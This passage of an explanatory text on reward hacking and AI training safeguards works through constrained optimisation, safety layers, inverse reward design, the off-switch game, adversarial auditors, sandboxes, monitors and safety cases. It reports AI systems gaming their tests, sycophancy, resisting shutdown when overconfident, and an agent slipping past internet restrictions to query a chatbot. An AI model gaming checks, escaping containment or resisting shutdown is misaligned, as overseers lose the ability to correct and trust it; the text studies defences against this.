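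Each bound applies only to the system version and kinds of input sampled. An audit of the grocery robot in quiet suburbs does not cover market streets, and last month's audit may not apply to this month's policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. In another case, a weak medical judge became less reliable during training, and the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 per cent. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training.

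Auditing more often raises the chance that at least one audit gives a bound that is too low. With ten audits at 95 per cent confidence, that chance can reach 40 per cent. Raising the confidence of each audit to 99.5 per cent keeps it below 5 per cent, but establishing a 1 per cent bound then takes about 530 clean checks instead of 300.

After stopping a run, the developer should go back to a version of the system from before the problem appeared, because repairing the check may not remove what the system has learned. Egashira and colleagues switched between a faulty checker and the exact one during training. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to restart progress in stalled runs, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, in most cases the model kept producing the trigger.

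A repaired check also has to go through the earlier tests again, and the count of clean audits restarts from zero. This may happen many times in a long run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited the tasks before launch and still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it. One set of programming tasks revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the solution in the project's version history.

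## Adding to the gate or replacing it

A designer who doubts that a gate is enough can handle violations differently in training, correct the system's actions as it takes them, or restrict what the system can do. Each approach relies less on some of the five assumptions but still depends on others.

| Approach | What matters less | What the designer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the average number of violations | The size of the penalty | The right condition, and a signal that stays accurate |
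| A filter that corrects each action | The size of the penalty, and what the policy learned | The right condition, an accurate signal, and good predictions of what each action will do |
| A system that treats the reward as evidence | A complete written condition | A sound model of what people might want and how they express it |
| A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour | A signal that survives heavy optimisation | Familiar behaviour that is acceptable, and a reward that tracks the intended value there |
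| A gate trained against an attacker | A reward model that survives heavy optimisation | An auditor that recognises tricks the attacker never found |
| Permissions, approval and stopping rules | Good behaviour by the trained system | Restrictions it can't get round, and people who notice problems in time |

### A limit on the average number of violations

Constrained optimisation keeps the condition out of the task score and states it as a separate requirement:

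maximise the expected task score, subject to expected cost ≤ d

If the cost is 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 for any other trip, d is the collision rate that the grocery chain will accept. A common training method maximises

task score − λ × (cost − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The multiplier sets the penalty for collisions, which rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

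Take the two routes from the discussion of penalties. The safe one earns 10, and the fast one earns 12 but ends in a collision one trip in ten. This time the robot keeps its task score after a collision. The chain sets d at 0.01 and η at 100, so the fast route scores higher as long as 12 − 0.1λ is above 10, which means λ below 20. If λ starts at 15, the robot takes the fast route and its average cost is 0.10. The update gives

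λ = 15 + 100 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 24

At this value of λ, the fast route is worth 12 − 2.4 = 9.6, so the robot switches to the safe one. Each update on the safe route lowers λ by 1, until λ falls below 20 and the robot goes back to the fast route.

Over many updates, the robot takes the fast route about one time in ten and has a collision on 1 per cent of trips. The best policy within the limit picks the fast route at random, equally often, for an average score of 10.2. If the limit is above zero and collisions help with the task, the best-scoring policy therefore has as many collisions as the limit allows. With d set to zero, λ would never fall and the robot would stay on the safe route. But if every available route carried some risk, no policy could meet a limit of zero and λ would rise for ever.

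The chain can also combine the limit with a gate. If a collision sets the trip's task score to zero, the fast route averages 10.8 before the penalty, and λ only has to exceed 8 instead of 20.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained optimisation to language models in *Safe RLHF*. People compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08 per cent for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45 per cent, and the answers also became more helpful. The researchers collected new data between rounds, including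 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, so the limit accounts for only part of this improvement. They also tried fixed weights for helpfulness and cost, which tended to improve one while making the other worse.

A limit on average cost lets very harmless answers make up for a very harmful one, just as a weighted sum lets helpfulness make up for harm. For example, nine very harmless answers with a cost of −1 each and one very harmful answer with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero. A gate avoids this weakness. Giving every harmless answer a cost of exactly zero would also prevent it.

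### Correcting the action before the system takes it

A limit that holds only on average doesn't protect the particular person in front of the robot. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted a robot or a data centre's cooling system never to cross a limit, even while learning. Their paper, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, adds a "safety layer" between the policy and the machine. The policy proposes an action, and the layer predicts its effect. If the predicted effect would cross a limit, the layer substitutes the nearest action that would not.

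The layer relies on a simple model of one step ahead:

next safety signal ≈ current signal + g × action

A neural network supplies g, which measures how strongly the action affects the signal in the current situation. When the prediction exceeds the limit, the layer subtracts

g × (predicted signal − limit) / g²

from the action. If an action has several parts, such as the thrust of two engines, g has one number for each part and g² is the sum of their squares.

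Suppose the grocery robot is 1.5 metres from a pedestrian and must stay at least 1 metre away. The signal is minus the distance, so it starts at −1.5 and has a limit of −1. The policy proposes driving towards the pedestrian at 2 metres per second for half a second. The half-second duration makes g equal to 0.5, and the predicted signal is −0.5. This is 0.5 over the limit, so the layer subtracts 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1 from the speed. At 1 metre per second, the robot ends the step exactly 1 metre away.

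Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the system had to steer a ball towards a moving target without leaving a box. In the other two, it had to fly a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. They compared the layer with reward shaping, in this case a penalty for coming near a wall, and tried six widths for the penalised zone. At every width, a significant share of runs still ended in a violation. The safety layer prevented violations in all ten training runs on all four tasks.

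The layer also helped the system learn. A violation ended the run, and the only reward in the spaceship tasks was 1,000 points for reaching the target. A system that kept hitting walls therefore rarely earned any reward, and only the version with the safety layer learned to fly the spaceship. The comparison is a little unfair to reward shaping, because the penalties were always about as large as the task reward and the researchers did not report trying larger ones.

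This kind of filter works in deployment as well as in training. The robot that never learned to stop for people would still slow down in the market street if its sensors detected them and the layer's predictions were accurate there. The filter therefore partly addresses goal misgeneralisation, which no change to the reward formula can do by itself.

But the safety layer needs a model of the environment. Dalal and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 runs of random actions per task, and those runs could end in a violation. They say that in a real plant a cautious backup controller would take over at that point. Low prediction error did not guarantee safety. When they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each run, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the layer was less effective at keeping the agent safe.

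The method also assumes that a correction over one or a few steps is enough to avoid a violation. This assumption is reasonable for a slow robot with some margin, but not for a car already going too fast to stop. The formula allows for only one active limit at a time, so a robot between two pedestrians would need a more complex calculation. The layer can't correct for anything the sensors miss.

Dalal and colleagues suggest that when a system chooses from a fixed list of actions, a classifier could remove the unsafe ones. A language model's output filter works similarly, and its protection depends on how often the classifier passes unsafe outputs or blocks safe ones.

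### Treating the reward as evidence

Limits and filters still assume that the designer has named the right condition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) relaxes that assumption. In this method, the system treats the written reward as evidence of the designer's goal rather than as the goal itself. It infers what the designer might have wanted from the formula and the situations they had in mind when they wrote it.

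The method assumes that designers usually pick formulas that work well in those situations:

P(formula | intended value) ∝ exp(β × intended value of the behaviour that the formula produces there)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into probabilities for the different intended values.

Suppose the grocery robot's formula rewards fast delivery and doesn't mention people. At first, the robot considers it equally likely that the chain doesn't mind it driving through crowds and that the chain counts this as a loss of 10. On a crowded market street, driving through earns 0.9 for the delivery and waiting earns 0.7.

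If the chain wrote the formula for empty suburbs, leaving people out is no evidence of whether it minds, because a formula that mentioned them would have produced the same trips. The probability that the chain minds stays at 50 per cent. Driving through the crowd then has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 10) = −4.1, so the robot waits. If the chain wrote the formula for market streets, leaving people out is strong evidence that it doesn't mind. With β = 1 and a choice between the two formulas, a chain that minded would have left people out only about 0.006 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for one that didn't. The probability that the chain minds falls to 0.01 per cent, so the robot drives through.

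Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds. In one, the designer wrote the reward with grass and dirt paths in mind, and lava appeared only later. A system that took the reward literally crossed the lava, while one that assumed the worst value the designer could plausibly have intended for lava went round it. The same caution also leads a system to avoid a new kind of pavement even when it is safe.

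A related model, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), analyses when this kind of uncertainty gives a system a reason to let people switch it off. The system has a plan and is unsure whether people would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. If the person always stops harmful plans and allows helpful ones, proposing is never worse than acting at once. It is strictly better if the system thinks the plan could be harmful or helpful.

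But people make mistakes, and the system's confidence determines how many it will tolerate. In the table, a helpful plan is worth 10, a harmful one −20 and switching off 0.

| Chance of harm, according to the system | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

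A system that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking a judge, even a perfect one. In this model, the last row applies to a system that treats a gated reward as its whole goal and knows how its plan will score.

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the system's uncertainty can be wrong. Its reason to accept shutdown comes from its model of what people might want, and programmers can make mistakes in that model just as they can in a reward. Suppose the true chance of harm is 20 per cent, the system puts it at 1 per cent, and the person judges wrongly one time in ten. The system acts without asking, which has a true expected value of 4, although asking would have had an expected value of 6.8. Carey constructs cases in which errors of this type remove all incentive to obey a shutdown command.

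One reply is that some mistakes are safer than others. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a system tends to obey too little if its model leaves out something people care about, and to obey more if its model includes irrelevant extras. Designers can therefore make the model broad. Milli and colleagues also suggest that a system can start by obeying and check whether its orders make sense under its model. If they don't, the model is probably missing something.

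This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A broad model still has to include the thing that matters, or something close to it, and the check works only if people's orders reveal the gap. The results also come from simplified models, not from systems as complex as today's language models. Carey proposes making shutdown depend on one small component that engineers can verify, instead of on everything the system believes about human preferences.

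### Staying near behaviour that people already trust

Another way to cope with a faulty reward is to limit how hard the system pursues it. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a bound on what can go wrong. They start from a base policy that people already find acceptable, and let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

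true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Both gains are averages relative to the base policy, measured in its standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the squared relative change in how often each combination of situation and action occurs, averaged over the base policy's behaviour.

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder unrelated to it. A new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² standard deviations, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

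With r = 0.6, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.5 with χ² = 0.25 improves the true reward by at least (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.17. A policy that raises the proxy by 1.2 but moves further, to χ² = 4, has a lower bound of −0.67 on that improvement, so it could leave the true reward lower than before training even though it scores higher on the proxy.

Developers more often penalise the KL divergence. In the earlier example of extreme errors, where a policy gave very rare answers far more often, the KL divergence was only 0.13 nats, while the chi-squared divergence was about 10,000. The bound doesn't cover that example because the errors have infinite variance, but a chi-squared penalty would be much harder to evade in this way.

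Laidlaw and colleagues also measure a policy's divergence by the situations it leads to, not only by its actions. A robot that steers one degree further left than usual has barely changed its actions, but after fifty metres it may be in the road. In four realistic settings, including language-model training, they found that a chi-squared penalty on changes in which situations the policy visits prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on changes in its actions.

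The designer needs an acceptable base policy and a proxy that tracks the true reward under it. Nobody can compute r exactly, because that would require the true reward, but people could estimate it by judging a sample of trips. The bound applies only to the environment where the designer measured r and χ², so even if a robot stayed close to good behaviour in the suburbs, the bound doesn't guarantee how it will behave in the market street.

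### Training the gate against an attacker

A designer can also keep the product and try to build a better gate. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The Hacker, a language model, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. The Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's tricks from good answers. It uses the reward model's internal activity instead of the final score, because tricks and good answers can have nearly the same score.

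The Auditor's training data come from two sources. Answers that people preferred serve as good examples. The tricks are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer, but whose internal activity differs from the rejected answer's in another direction than the preferred answer's does. When the contest is over, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a fresh copy of the model on

gated reward = reward-model score × A<sup>γ</sup>

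where A is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and γ sets how strict the gate is. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for tricks. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4 per cent.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. An answer counts as sycophantic if it gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees, and a program counts as gaming its tests if, for example, it contains the expected outputs. The third column of figures comes from retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor.

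| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Auditor's gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The gate had little effect on quality. Helpfulness in the sycophancy test was 78.6, compared with 79.2 under the ordinary reward, and the share of programs that passed separate tests rose from 37.1 to 38.4 per cent. The results are good evidence that a learned gate can reduce reward hacking, but it does not guarantee safe behaviour, since the model still gamed its tests almost five times as often as before training.

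All of this depends on the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified between 4.4 and 8.6 per cent of answers, depending on the task and the kind of error. Other figures in the same paper are less favourable, including an AUC of 0.82 for sycophancy. The AUC is the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random trick, and guessing would give 0.5. The error rates reported for sycophancy, 6.8 and 8.6 per cent, would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results can't describe the same set of answers.

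The Auditor also does worse on tricks unlike those it was trained on. Its AUC stayed at 0.75 to 0.77 when it was trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, but was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and test gaming. When used during model training, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, whereas one trained on test gaming reduced it to 19.6 per cent.

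Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the Auditor is safe because the Hacker searched harder for ways past it than an ordinary model would. That is plausible for the tricks the Hacker found, but a longer run or a more capable model might find others. A frozen Auditor would not learn to detect these, so audits of accepted outputs would still be necessary. Beigi and colleagues also note that their method may miss faults that come from the human preferences themselves. If people preferred confident wrong answers, the Auditor would learn to treat such answers as genuine.

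### Safeguards outside the reward

Some safeguards work regardless of the reward and what the system learned to pursue. For example, the grocery chain could fit its robot with a mechanical speed limit of 4 kilometres an hour. The robot might still hit someone, but it would be moving slowly.

For a language model that runs programs, the equivalent is a restriction on what it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes (closed environments that limit their privileges) and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It then looks for gaps by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI says the July attack on Hugging Face showed that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. In September, another of its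 agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

Human approval is a second layer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low-severity. The replay covered only known failures, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

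Approval also depends on the user paying attention. If a system asks for permission 1,000 times a day and two of the requests are harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.8 per cent of the time. A monitor that shows the user only suspicious actions reduces this problem, but harmful actions it misses go ahead without approval.

Stopping rules specify in advance what will halt the system. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. Whether that is fast enough depends on the system. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel more than 50 metres in that time, so it needs an automatic brake.

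A developer also needs a rule for when training may continue. Other industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training, stating that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

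Under the guidelines, developers should provide evidence on alignment training, containment and live monitoring. For alignment training, they should find and repair tasks that reward cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they should also track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions from monitors.

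Much of the rest concerns who can stop a run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

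For the grocery robot, these rules would require the chain to show how often the sensor misses a collision, what its audits found and why the robot can't disable its speed limit. A new way of fooling the sensor would reopen the case even if nobody had been hurt.

The guidelines have limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. The Indian Express notes that they cover reinforcement learning only, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. The November post goes further, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted harmful behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. For the grocery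 chain, this would mean recording every time the speed limiter held back a robot accelerating towards a pedestrian, because the injury figures alone would not show that training had gone wrong.
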